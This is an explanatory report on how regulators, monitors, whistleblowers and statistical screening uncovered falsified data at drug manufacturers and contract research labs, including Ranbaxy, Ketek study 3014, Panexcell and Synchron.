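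These results don't prove that inspectors spend their time on faults that do not matter, although a critic could draw that conclusion. A test of 323 products would probably miss a fault that affects one batch in a thousand, as well as any defect that the standard tests cannot detect. The laboratories also tested the tablets and not the records behind them, so a plant that had forged half its paperwork could still have passed.

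## How was data fraud by drug manufacturers caught?

Ranbaxy Laboratories, once India's largest drugmaker, invented or falsified test data for years, while FDA officials reported that its products passed their laboratory checks. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies as part of a $500 million settlement. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) reconstructed events inside the company from more than 1,000 confidential documents and from interviews with former employees. Court filings and FDA letters support much of what she reports about the American market, but her account of what the directors knew has less support from official documents.

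| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August to late 2004 | An internal review finds invented data, and the head of research tells directors and resigns |
| December 2004 | FDA inspectors find nothing wrong at the Paonta Sahib plant |
| August 2005 | Dinesh Thakur, a former employee, writes to the FDA |
| February 2006 | FDA inspectors return to Paonta Sahib and find serious violations |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends a warning letter and puts new drugs from the plant on hold |
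| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's American headquarters |
| April 2007 | Thakur files a whistleblower lawsuit |
| March 2008 | Inspectors find signatures by employees who were not in the building |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs |
| February 2009 | The FDA invokes its Application Integrity Policy |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy accepts a court order to reform |
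| May 2013 | The American subsidiary pleads guilty |

### The internal review of 2004

The first sign of fraud at Ranbaxy came when the World Health Organization (WHO) inspected Vimta Laboratories, a CRO that had tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs in people, and found identical results for different patients. Vimta maintains that it carried out the studies as required. Rajinder Kumar, who had just joined Ranbaxy as head of research, heard from a colleague that the problems went well beyond Vimta. In August 2004 he told Thakur, an engineer who managed the company's research information, to put his other work aside and find out how far they went.

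Thakur's staff looked for the data behind the claims Ranbaxy had made to regulators in each country. They had preliminary answers in ten days because they could open the archives and question colleagues, who, by Thakur's account, did not hide what they were doing. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of 163 products approved and sold in Brazil since 2000. Company scientists described using the brand-name drug in place of Ranbaxy's version in bioequivalence studies, the small trials meant to show that a generic reaches the blood as the original does. Thakur's team also heard that Ranbaxy officials had forged a written procedure and left it in a steam room overnight to make the paper look old.

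Late that year Kumar told five members of a board committee that more than 200 products in over 40 countries rested partly on fabricated data. He wanted to withdraw the affected drugs, repeat the tests and tell the regulators. The directors did not back him, and he resigned within two days. Ranbaxy then took seven HIV drugs off the WHO's approved list and promised to retest them. According to Eban, executives had decided to disclose nothing else, though the withdrawal looked candid from outside.

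In December 2004, within weeks of that meeting, FDA inspectors found no problems at the plant in Paonta Sahib, in northern India. The company's own consultants had warned of manufacturing violations in 2003 and did so again in 2005, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

### The tip and the 2006 inspections

Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005, after the company accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says its computer staff planted the evidence. On 15 August he wrote to regulators in several countries under a false name, posing as a Ranbaxy scientist and using deliberately broken English. When nobody answered, he wrote to the FDA's commissioner, and Edwin Rivera-Martinez, the official in charge of preapproval investigations, arranged a call.

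Ten days after the call, the FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV drug for children. Rivera-Martinez told Thakur that the decision had been made before he contacted the agency and that only proof of fraud could reverse it. The FDA still had to find that evidence itself. In October 2005, Rivera-Martinez's division requested urgent inspections of Paonta Sahib and of Dewas, a plant south of New Delhi. It advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because the informant had said that the company forged records overnight.

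The FDA then gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of its inspections. In January 2006 Thakur relayed reports from former colleagues that senior managers were staying at both plants, producing the documents inspectors might want.

Despite Ranbaxy's preparations, inspectors at Paonta Sahib found problems with its stability testing, in which a manufacturer stores samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them every few months to establish how long the drug lasts. The inspectors found hundreds of samples in refrigerators, and the logbooks did not identify them or explain why they were there. Ranbaxy later counted 239 samples for American applications in the refrigerators that week. It had told the FDA that it kept such samples at room temperature, or warmer for accelerated tests. Most drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so a refrigerated tablet may pass a test that it would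 have failed if stored at room temperature.

After the inspection, Ranbaxy told the FDA that a handwritten master list identified every sample in its storage chambers. Inspectors had asked for the sample logbook, but nobody had mentioned such a list, according to *Ranbaxy Laboratories, Ltd et al v. Burwell et al*, a 2015 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that draws on the FDA's internal file.

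The inspectors did worse at Dewas, which they visited in February and March 2006. A year earlier, the head of stability testing there had written in an email, copied to the chief executive, that data were not available for any of 22 priority products. The FDA found some problems during the 2006 visit but judged them "not significant", as an official recalled in FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). Two years later, the agency found violations at Dewas serious enough to block the plant's drugs at the border.

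### An audit and a gate log

In response to the 2006 warning letter, Ranbaxy hired the consultancy Parexel to check its stability data. The FDA asked for the results that September. Ranbaxy refused, arguing that staff would be less candid with auditors if the regulator could read what they said. The FDA would not lift its hold on new drugs without the reports, and in July 2007 the company's lawyers handed over those on stability testing. Ranbaxy continued to withhold other Parexel audits.

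These reports gave the FDA its most detailed evidence. For Ranbaxy's pending applications, they listed 2,257 wrong test dates and 1,385 errors in entries for test results. An audit of 15 approved applications found another 1,676 errors. Ranbaxy presented them as mistakes to correct, and a count of errors alone can't distinguish carelessness from fraud. But FDA (2009) describes results that Ranbaxy had reported for the required intervals, such as 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, although the laboratory had run all the tests on the same day or within a few days. This pattern suggests fraud, because careless errors would sometimes have produced dates that hurt the company.

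The FDA found that one of Ranbaxy's corrections would have changed a conclusion about a drug's stability, although Ranbaxy insisted that none did. In the original data, one batch passed its test for an impurity, but in the corrected data the impurity was over the limit. The corrections were also inconsistent with one another. For the cholesterol drug simvastatin, Ranbaxy submitted two sets of corrected reports on the same batches. Three employees had prepared, checked and approved each set, yet some test dates and results differed between them. Only one set disclosed that samples had spent up to 116 days in a refrigerator.

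In March 2008 inspectors went to Batamandi, which Ranbaxy had registered as a new and separate plant. They compared the signatures in its production records with the security guards' gate log. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) lists 14 equipment-cleaning records signed by supervisors who, according to the log, had not entered the plant that day. In four batch records, the person who had supposedly checked production steps was absent. In three others, the employees who had supposedly done the work had already gone home.

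Ranbaxy objected that nobody had intended the gate log to be accurate, but in the same paragraph it cited the log to show that one of the employees had been present on other days. It also admitted that another man had asked a colleague to bring the records to him at the main Paonta Sahib site, where he signed them. He believed he could certify that he had checked an activity without watching it. That may have been ignorance more than deceit, but either way the second signature didn't show that a second person had watched the work. Whoever filled in the batch records had apparently not thought about the guards, who had no reason to make their log agree with the paperwork. The FDA concluded that Batamandi was part of the existing plant and cancelled its separate registration.

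### The search and the product tests

On 14 February 2007, armed FDA investigators searched Ranbaxy's headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey, and took away the computers. The search meant that investigators no longer depended on the company to choose which files they saw. In July 2008 the Justice Department asked a court to make Ranbaxy surrender the remaining audits. Its motion, as quoted by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, cited "allegations from reliable sources and supporting documents" that pointed to systematic fraud. That wording does not separate what agents seized from what Thakur and others had given them, so it is hard to say how much the seized material added.

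Tests of the drugs themselves gave conflicting results. In September 2008 FDA officials told reporters that every sample they had tested from the two plants met its specifications. But the agency had reported in a June 2006 warning letter that certain drugs from Paonta Sahib lost strength within three to six months of release, well before their expiry dates. The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006) identifies one as isotretinoin, an acne medicine that Ranbaxy sold as Sotret. Both statements can be right only if the officials meant different samples. Ranbaxy blamed the FDA's test method at the time, but later admitted in its guilty plea that it had sold adulterated drugs, including Sotret.

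Old samples were the most useful because false stability data hide how a medicine changes after months on a shelf. A laboratory that tested only fresh capsules could easily have missed the problem.

### From import ban to guilty plea

On 16 September 2008, three years after Thakur's first message, the FDA blocked imports from Paonta Sahib and Dewas. The ban covered more than 30 drugs, 11 of which the agency had approved since he first wrote. It exempted capsules of the antiviral ganciclovir because Ranbaxy was the only supplier. The FDA did not recall the drugs already in pharmacies, and it advised patients to keep taking them.

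In February 2009 the agency went further and invoked its Application Integrity Policy against Paonta Sahib. The FDA had adopted this policy in 1991, after a scandal in which generic-drug companies fabricated data and bribed officials, and had used it only a handful of times. Under the policy, when the agency finds a pattern of untrue statements, it stops its normal scientific review of a company's affected applications and first assesses whether the data are valid. The company ordinarily has to submit a new application that identifies what was false in the old one, and its president or another responsible executive must certify that the new one is true.

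The policy covered only data from Paonta Sahib, so Ranbaxy could still get around it. The company had planned to make its generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor at an Indian plant that the FDA later blacklisted. It moved production to the United States, and the FDA approved the drug in November 2011. Sales in the first six months brought in $600 million before costs, more than the entire later settlement.

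The FDA had also failed to enforce its own hold. In 2007 and 2008 it gave tentative approval to five Ranbaxy drugs from Paonta Sahib. Tentative approval means that a generic drug qualifies for approval but must wait for a patent or similar protection to expire. It can also preserve a company's claim to be the only generic seller for 180 days, which can be worth up to several hundred million dollars. The agency gave the first of these approvals two days after Ranbaxy's lawyers threatened to sue. Judge Beryl Howell compared the handling of the next four to a child's game of telephone because staff pasted in the reasoning from earlier emails without asking whether it still applied.

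In 2014 the FDA revoked two of the five approvals, and Howell upheld its right to do so. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA wins Ranbaxy ANDA approval suit as judge raises ‘grave concerns’* (2015) reports that she called the failure "stunning" but also found that Ranbaxy had stymied the agency "at nearly every turn".

The Justice Department's civil case against Ranbaxy ended in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The department's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* accuses the company of backdating tests and submitting results for test samples that did not exist. The decree required Ranbaxy to hire outside auditors, withdraw any application that contained false data, and set up an office of data reliability.

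In May 2013, Ranbaxy USA pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs from the two plants, failing to file required reports, and making false statements to the FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors did not charge any current or former executives. The violations continued after the penalty, and FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* records bans on two more of the company's Indian plants, in September 2013 and January 2014.

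### Thakur's reward

Thakur received about $48.6 million under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has obtained public money dishonestly. He alleged in his lawsuit that Ranbaxy had caused public health programmes, including Medicare and Medicaid, to pay for drugs that did not match their specifications or approved formulas. *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* notes that the federal government and several states later joined the case. When the federal government joins, the whistleblower normally gets between 15% and 25% of what it recovers.

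The court keeps such a lawsuit under seal, secret even from the defendant, while the government investigates. Stein Mitchell, the firm that represented Thakur, describes this secrecy as part of the law's protection. His complaint became public only with the settlement, six years after he filed it. The act also forbids employers to retaliate, but this did little for Thakur, who was in India and had already resigned. He feared for his family and hired a security company to guard his home around the clock.

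The reward can't explain why he came forward. He wrote to the FDA in August 2005 but found a lawyer only after March 2007, and he told Eban that until then he had no idea what a whistleblower was in law. The reward may help explain how he could keep going for another six years, since lawyers who expect a share can take on a client who can't pay them by the hour. The scheme pays only when the US government or a state has lost money, so an employee who could prove only that Ranbaxy had invented its data for Brazil would have had no claim.

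### Able Laboratories and AveXis

When a batch failed a test at Able Laboratories, a generic-drug maker in New Jersey, staff replaced the result with a passing one. FDA inspectors who arrived in May 2005 found that staff had cut and pasted chromatograms, swapped vials, changed the recorded weights of samples and altered the settings used to process the data. The printed reports looked fine, but the evidence was in the laboratory's computers, where the chromatography software still held the failing runs and an audit trail that the quality unit had not reviewed.

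The practice seems to have gone on for years, and Able had reportedly passed seven FDA inspections, at which inspectors relied mainly on paper records. Accounts of the case usually cite an insider's tip as the first signal, although the public evidence for this is weaker than in the Ranbaxy case. The electronic files quickly confirmed the fraud. Able stopped production and recalled all its products within weeks, and by July it had filed for bankruptcy. Four former employees, including the vice president responsible for quality control, later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

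AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Novartis, reported itself to the FDA, but only after the agency had approved its treatment, Zolgensma. Zolgensma is a gene therapy for infants with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The FDA began reviewing the application in late 2018 and approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June, AveXis told the agency that somebody had manipulated data from mouse tests used to compare the potency of different batches. The company had known of the allegation since 14 March, ten weeks before the approval. Novartis said it had wanted to finish its own investigation first.

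Neither the FDA's reviewers nor its inspectors noticed a problem before approval. Inspectors went to the company's San Diego laboratory that summer and confirmed discrepancies in the records. The FDA concluded that the results in children still supported the treatment and left it on the market. It initially said it might seek civil or criminal penalties, but closed the matter in 2020 without imposing any. That outcome gives companies little reason to report similar problems promptly, before approval.

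### Records in the rubbish

Even without a tip, inspectors sometimes catch a company destroying evidence. In 2013, an inspector at a plant of the Indian drugmaker Wockhardt noticed records in a waste area and asked an employee to bring them to him. The employee brought different papers and said there were no others. The inspector went back and found the records he had first seen in another bag, according to RAPS. They included master batch records and worksheets of raw test data.

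In a more recent case with larger consequences, FDA inspectors at an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant in Sanand, in western India, found a truck loaded with plastic bags of shredded and torn documents in November 2022. The documents included records from the quality-control laboratory. The inspectors also learned that an analyst had poured acid into a bin to destroy printouts from a laboratory balance. The FDA described the destruction in a warning letter in July 2023.

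The plant had supplied American hospitals for years, so earlier inspections had not kept its products out. It made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a basic cancer drug, and when Intas halted production, some hospitals had to ration treatment. The scraps proved that staff had destroyed records they were required to keep, but not how long this had gone on or how many of the missing results were failures.

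## How was fabricated clinical-trial data caught?

Because trial data usually pass through several organisations, more people have a chance to notice fraud than in a factory. In two of the cases below, somebody noticed the fraud months or years before a regulator heard about it. Other frauds were discovered only when inspectors searched a laboratory's files, or when a reviewer saw that different volunteers' blood results were too similar.

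### Who checks trial data

The sponsor's monitors visit trial sites during a trial to carry out source data verification. Many sponsors hire a CRO to do this and send their own auditors to check the CRO's work. A CRO that runs studies in its own clinic and laboratory also has internal quality staff. All these people work, directly or indirectly, for a company that hopes the trial will succeed.

Government inspectors have no such interest, but they usually arrive after the trial has ended and can visit only some of the sites. One FDA office inspects bioequivalence and laboratory safety studies. In 2025 it considered more than 500 sites for inspection and evaluated more than 200, some remotely, according to FDA's *Office of Translational Sciences 2025 Annual Report*.

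### Ketek: the monitors' warnings

In 2001 the drug company Aventis began study 3014, a safety trial of its antibiotic Ketek. The trial enrolled 24,000 patients in five months, at $400 per patient, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ketek*. The plan allowed up to 50 patients per site, but Aventis raised the limit to 500 in December 2001. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, who practised alone in rural Alabama and had never taken part in an FDA-regulated study, enrolled more patients than any other doctor: 407, worth about $163,000 at that rate.

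Aventis had hired a CRO called PPD to monitor the trial. On their first visit, in November 2001, PPD's monitors saw that the study coordinator was filling in the dates on patients' consent forms. By early March 2002 they had a long list of worries, which the FDA later set out in a warning letter to the sponsor:

- Blood results from different patients were so alike that they might have come from one sample.
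- On many days the site had enrolled 10 to 15 or more patients, seconds or a minute apart.
- Most of these bursts of enrolment took place while the office was closed for lunch.
- The site had reported no side effects at all for its first 360 patients.
- The signature on one consent form looked like the coordinator's handwriting.

PPD had sent one monitor, Ann Marie Cisneros, specifically to look for evidence of fraud. At a later congressional hearing, a member recalled how troubled Cisneros had been after two days at the site, according to a transcript on Vote Smart.

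Aventis held a conference call with PPD on 4 March and asked one of its statisticians to examine the blood results. He planned to calculate how likely so many matching samples were to arise by chance, but could not decide what should count as a match. He then compared Kirkman-Campbell's site with the two next-largest. Its results varied less within a day than he expected, but so did those at one of the other two, and he concluded that a systematic pattern was unlikely. Nobody seems to have investigated whether the other site's data was also fabricated. The statistician also checked patients' dates of birth, because people who make up dates tend to favour numbers ending in 0 and 5. He found no such preference, but this check would not have caught a doctor who used the details of real people.

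The company's other responses were mostly paperwork. It asked Kirkman-Campbell for explanations, many of which never came. Staff wrote more than 125 "memos to file" recording violations at her site, most of them after her patients had finished the study. An Aventis manager told the FDA that the memos served to train the investigator, then conceded that training her by then had little value. The monitoring plan called for checking 25% of patients against their medical notes, but by the March call PPD and Aventis had checked 12% of hers. Aventis did not remove her from the trial or alert the FDA, and it submitted the results in July 2002.

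FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceedings and Opportunity to Explain* records that an FDA inspector visited Kirkman-Campbell's trial site in October 2002. The routine visit to validate data raised the suspicion that she had invented patients. A further investigation established that she had falsified report forms and created documents for a patient who did not exist. She pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. The FDA inspected eight of the trial's sites in all and judged the data from four unreliable.

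The FDA approved Ketek in 2004 without relying on study 3014, according to FDAnews' *FDA Criticizes Sanofi-Aventis for Failing to Act on Ketek Trial*. In *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, Senator Grassley's office reported that an internal memorandum from March of that year had found "multiple instances of fraud" in the study, and objected that the agency kept citing the study as evidence of safety.

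The inspector used much the same records that PPD's monitors had seen eight months earlier. Aventis had good information but also a strong reason to prefer innocent explanations.

### Cetero: an employee's complaint

Cetero Research's Houston laboratory measured drug levels in blood samples for companies around the world. An employee there says they first told managers about misconduct in June 2007, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA says Cetero faked docs, manipulated samples at lab* (2011). The company began investigating only after the employee made a formal complaint in April 2009. That June, the employee went to the FDA, and Cetero contacted the agency shortly afterwards. Cetero Research (2011) later called this self-reporting and described the problem as a small number of chemists recording inaccurate times.

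Patrick Stone, the FDA agent who led the inspection in May 2010, had visited the laboratory many times over the previous decade for routine inspections, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*. This time he knew what to look for. By Stone's account, as told to ProPublica, the laboratory's president handed over eight carts stacked with boxes of files and said, "You got us." (The president declined to comment.)

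In July 2011 the FDA announced that more than five years of Cetero's laboratory work, from April 2005 to June 2010, was potentially unreliable. It asked drug companies to repeat or completely reanalyse the studies done before March 2008, and to have outside auditors check those from the following 18 months, as RAPS reports. About 100 drugs were affected. The FDA refused to name them, citing commercial confidentiality, but ProPublica's *Six Drugs the FDA Doesn't Want You to Know* identified six. The agency withdrew none of the drugs from sale. In October 2010 it had approved another company's drug based on Cetero tests, five months after its inspectors had cited the laboratory for falsifying data.

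### GVK Biosciences: one person's heartbeat

In May 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research organization in Hyderabad that tested generic drugs for the European market. Volunteers in its trials had electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, as a safety check. The shape of an ECG differs from person to person. When the inspectors compared ECGs filed under different volunteers' names, many appeared to come from the same person.

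They found falsified ECGs in all nine studies they examined, which spanned about five years, and alleged that at least ten employees had taken part, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015). The ECGs were a simple safety check and did not determine whether a generic passed. But staff who faked them might have faked other data too, so regulators could no longer assume that the blood results were genuine.

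EMA reviewed more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines that GVK had tested. It had enough evidence from other sources to keep over 300 on the market and recommended suspending about 700, according to GaBI Online's *EMA recommends suspending generics from GVK Bio*. Countries could keep a medicine on the market if patients had no substitute, but its maker had to supply new data within 12 months. EMA's *GVK Biosciences* reports no evidence of harm or of medicines failing to work. The agency confirmed its recommendation in May 2015, according to Mezher (2015), *EMA Maintains Recommendation to Suspend Drugs for Data Integrity Issues*.

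A whistleblower may have helped the inspectors at GVK. In a lecture called *Data Manipulation in Bioequivalence*, Helmut Schütz, a consultant on bioequivalence at the Medical University of Vienna, lists GVK and Ranbaxy as cases in which a whistleblower gave inspectors details (Schütz, 2024). The official accounts of the GVK case mention only the inspection.

### Semler, Synapse and Applied Therapeutics: what inspectors found in the files

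FDA inspectors who visited Semler Research Center in Bangalore in autumn 2015 found a spreadsheet on the company's server. For one study, it listed volunteers 41 to 60 and, beside each, the number of an earlier volunteer whose blood plasma had replaced theirs. According to the inspectors' observations, volunteer 10's samples, taken after a dose of the original drug, replaced volunteer 41's samples after a dose of the generic.

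The inspectors asked Semler to plot the blood results for each listed pair, and the curves were almost identical. Semler replied that it had reanalysed some samples and got consistent results, which it thought impossible if anybody had swapped them. The FDA disagreed. A swapped sample should give the same result each time it is tested, so reanalysis could not show whose blood it was.

RAPS reports that Semler later sued, alleging that someone had planted the spreadsheet. A planted spreadsheet would not explain the matching curves, and auditors Semler hired saw the same trends and could find no physiological reason for them. In April 2016, FDA told sponsors to repeat all studies done at Semler (FDA, 2016). The World Health Organization and EMA then also took action.

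Spanish inspectors found irregularities in study data and poor control of documents and computer systems at Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune. Their findings led to a European review of roughly 400 generics, and in December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending most of them. In 2024 the FDA declared Synapse's trials unacceptable and downgraded several products, according to Citeline's *US FDA Deems Synapse's Clinical Trials 'Unacceptable'*.

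Inspectors can also find that records are missing. Applied Therapeutics, an American company, had sought approval to sell govorestat for galactosaemia, a rare inherited disorder that prevents the body from processing a sugar in milk. In a warning letter in November 2024, the FDA reported that somebody had deleted electronic trial data for all 47 children in the study, including the audit trails, before inspectors could examine them. The letter also cited dosing errors. The agency declined to approve govorestat, the only drug affected. The deletion left the FDA unable to check the results against the original data, though it does not prove that they were false.

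### How a laboratory can rescue a failing study

Semler's spreadsheet records a method that reviewers can also detect from the results alone. It depends on how bioequivalence studies work.

Each healthy volunteer takes both drugs on separate occasions: the generic, called the test product, and the original, called the reference. Staff draw blood at set times after each dose, and the laboratory plots the drug's concentration over time. The highest point on the curve is called Cmax. Each volunteer's ratio is their Cmax for the test product divided by their Cmax for the reference, and the study averages these ratios across volunteers. To pass, the 90% confidence interval around the average must normally lie between 80% and 125%. The total area under the curve must pass the same test.

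Suppose a laboratory analyses samples from the first half of the volunteers and finds an average test-to-reference ratio of 70%. Too little of the generic is reaching the blood, and an honest study would fail. *Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes how a dishonest laboratory could hide this. It discards the second half's samples, or never uses them, and analyses the first half's samples again under the second half's names, with test and reference swapped. The swap turns the ratio of 70% into 1 ÷ 0.7, or 143%, which cancels out the first half's result.

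This trick leaves two traces. The ratio shifts abruptly partway through the list of volunteers, and pairs of volunteers have nearly the same curves.

### Panexcell: a ratio that shifts midway

FDA inspectors went to Panexcell Clinical Lab, near Mumbai, in 2019. In one study of 24 volunteers, the ratio changed direction after the twelfth, so they asked the firm to calculate the result for each half separately. The FDA letter gives these figures for Cmax:

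| Volunteers | Average ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 71.3% | 64.8–78.4% | Fail |
| 13–24 | 141.8% | 124.3–161.8% | Fail |
| All 24 | 100.5% | 86.9–116.3% | Pass |

Averages of ratios are geometric, so the overall figure is the square root of the two halves multiplied together:

√(0.713 × 1.418) ≈ 1.005

The second half is also close to a mirror image of the first, since 1 ÷ 0.713 is 1.40.

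Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the two halves of the study. The halves differ by 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, and the widths of their confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.09 for that difference, so the gap is more than seven standard errors. If the volunteers came from one population in random order, a gap this large at the midpoint would occur in fewer than one in a million studies. A reviewer who searched every study for the most suspicious dividing point would find large gaps somewhat more often, but still far too rarely for chance to explain this one.

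Panexcell suggested that the drug behaved very differently from person to person, or that it had interacted with the volunteers in some unknown way. High variability would have scattered high and low ratios throughout the list, but here they were sorted by volunteer number. The FDA then found similar patterns in 11 more of the firm's studies. For most of these, Panexcell removed the volunteers with suspicious data, recalculated the results and reported that the study still passed. The FDA replied that the firm had no justification for removing them, and that doing so gave no reason to trust the remaining data.

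### Synchron: sixteen matching pairs

A study at Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad had the same shift. The ratio fell from 136% in volunteers 1–41 to 74% in volunteers 42–72. The study also had 16 pairs of volunteers with nearly identical concentration curves.

A group of 72 people contains 72 × 71 ÷ 2 = 2,556 possible pairs, so one pair could match by chance. If two unrelated volunteers had a one-in-5,000 chance of looking nearly identical, about 40% of honest studies of this size would contain at least one matching pair. Sixteen matching pairs would be practically impossible. Scheibner, one of the FDA inspectors who visited Synchron, makes the same point in the training talk *Analytical Data Integrity*, using an invented example in which one matching pair could be a coincidence but 18 could not.

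Each of the 16 pairs matched a volunteer from the first group with one from the second, which is further evidence because relabelling would produce this pattern. About half of all possible pairs cross the two groups, so 16 random pairs would all do so only about once in 70,000 tries.

The inspectors then found a loose notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said the employee in charge of the freezers had used it to track pre-dose samples that needed repeat analysis. The FDA checked this against the firm's own records. Samples from 66 volunteers had needed repeating, but the list had only 28 numbers, and the employee had not removed any pre-dose sample from the freezer for 13 of them. The explanation also did not account for why the numbers were in pairs.

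Synchron also argued that the matching curves were measurably different, but at most points on each pair, the difference was within the firm's own standard for two tests of the same sample. Finally, Synchron cited four of its other studies with similar shifts as evidence that such shifts were normal. The FDA looked at other laboratories' studies of the same drugs, found no such shifts, and concluded that the problem at Synchron was systemic.

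### The FDA's software and its part in these cases

The FDA has a program called DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny). Programs like it plot each volunteer's ratio in order, compare every curve with every other, and pick out the most similar pairs. A reviewer can therefore screen a study before anyone travels to the laboratory.

Tampal (2023), in *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors*, credits the action against Panexcell and Synchron mainly to "extensive investigative analysis by assessors". Inspectors had not issued a Form 483 at one of the two firms. Tampal does not name DABERS, so exactly how much it contributed is unclear. But statistical analysis clearly played a larger part in this action than in earlier cases, where regulators usually began with an informant or a document.

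*Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) describes what FDA reviewers do after the software flags a study. They look at the laboratory's other studies and at studies of the same drug done elsewhere. They check whether a generic that failed with many volunteers at one laboratory passed with fewer at the suspect one. They ask the applicant to explain, and can request a for-cause inspection. This work led to the FDA's most recent public case, against Raptim Research near Mumbai. Raptim had measured how drugs pass through samples of donated skin, and results from supposedly different donors in separate studies were nearly identical. After several inspections and an exchange of letters, the agency concluded in March 2025 that the firm seemed to have reused one donor's samples, according to RAPS.

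In September 2021 the FDA rejected every study Panexcell and Synchron had submitted. Under FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Data Integrity Violations at Panexcell Clinical Lab*, the affected generics stayed on sale, but with a "BX" rating, which means pharmacists should not automatically substitute them for the brand. Their makers had to repeat the studies elsewhere or withdraw the products. The FDA downgraded between 100 and 200 applications, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*.

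Some companies objected that past inspections and their own audits had found nothing wrong. Tampal answers that a past inspection offers little reassurance against deliberate manipulation, and that the FDA had found anomalies in applications those audits had cleared. Other companies offered to have the stored blood samples retested, but the FDA refused because the laboratory that had falsified the data had also kept the samples. By 2023 the agency had identified no shortages or significant safety problems, though companies had withdrawn many of the applications, some because the generic turned out not to be equivalent.

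### False alarms and evasion

None of these programs can test directly for fraud. Schütz notes that a proper statistical test would need a precise description of what manipulated data look like, and nobody has one. A reviewer has to judge how similar two people's curves must be before they count as suspicious, and the FDA acknowledges, in a passage Schütz quotes, that it has no practical guidelines on this. When a study treats volunteers in separate groups, the groups can also differ by chance.

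Wrongly rejecting a study hurts an honest company, since it may take a sound generic off the pharmacist's list. The notebook at Synchron and the spreadsheet at Semler therefore matter even though the statistics were already strong. An honest study could produce an odd pattern, but its laboratory would have no reason to keep a list of the matching pairs.

Dishonest laboratories can also adapt. Some of the programs are simple enough for a laboratory to write its own version and adjust false data until the program flags nothing. It could also dilute samples by varying amounts, or use spare samples from an unrelated study, so that no two curves in the application match. Comparing curves across studies would catch some of this reuse, as it did at Raptim, but only if the regulator has the data from both studies.

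### Central monitoring across trial sites

Large trials also allow comparisons between sites, because dozens or hundreds of sites measure the same things in similar patients. In central monitoring, a computer compares each site with all the others on many variables, such as average blood pressure, how much readings vary, and the rate of side effects. It then combines the results into one score for how unusual the site is.

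*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* tested statistical monitoring on an old trial with 60 centres, one of which was already known to have committed fraud. The method flagged five centres and ranked the fraudulent one second. The centre ranked first stood out because it had enrolled an unusual, older group of patients, not because of fraud. The threshold was a probability of 5%, so about three of 60 honest centres would cross it by chance alone. The top two centres both scored far beyond the threshold, so investigators would still have had to visit them, or at least study their records, to find out which was fraudulent.

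People who invent patients tend to make them too ordinary, sometimes close to average on every measure, whereas most real patients are unusual in some respect. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* added made-up patients to real data to test programs that look for this pattern. The programs caught some of them, but missed others when a site had only a few or when the data did not fit the programs' assumptions.

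Some methods do better when tested on a known fraud. *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, a review, describes a study by Van den Bor and colleagues in which certain settings always flagged the fraudulent centre and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others. Even at that rate, a trial with 500 sites would have about ten honest sites under suspicion. The researchers could also see which settings worked because they knew which centre was fraudulent, while a sponsor has to choose its settings during a trial without knowing that.

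Aventis's statistician had done a crude version of central monitoring by comparing Kirkman-Campbell's site with two others. With only three sites, he could not tell whether hers and one other were suspicious or all three were normal. PPD compared her site with nine others and saw that the same other site stood out.

### The cases compared

The table below includes the manufacturing cases as well as the trials. "Years undetected" is the time from the earliest known misconduct to when a regulator first learned of it. Most cases have no published start date.

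| Case | First signal | Confirmation | Years undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranbaxy | Former employee's tip, 2005 | Inspections, company audits, gate log | About 5, going by the internal review |
| Able Laboratories | Reportedly an insider's tip, 2005 | Electronic laboratory files | Unknown; passed seven inspections |
| AveXis | Company's own report, 2019 | FDA inspection | Less than 1 after it applied for approval |
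| Wockhardt | Inspector saw records in a waste area, 2013 | Same inspection | Unknown |
| Intas | Inspectors found shredded records, 2022 | Same inspection | Unknown |
| Ketek study 3014 | CRO's monitors, 2001–02 | FDA inspection and criminal investigation | Less than 1 |
| Cetero | Employee's complaint, 2007; reached the FDA in 2009 | FDA inspections, company investigation, outside audit | About 4 |
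| GVK Biosciences | French inspection, 2014, perhaps after a tip | Comparison of ECGs | About 6 |
| Semler | Spreadsheet on server, 2015 | Matching blood curves | Unknown |
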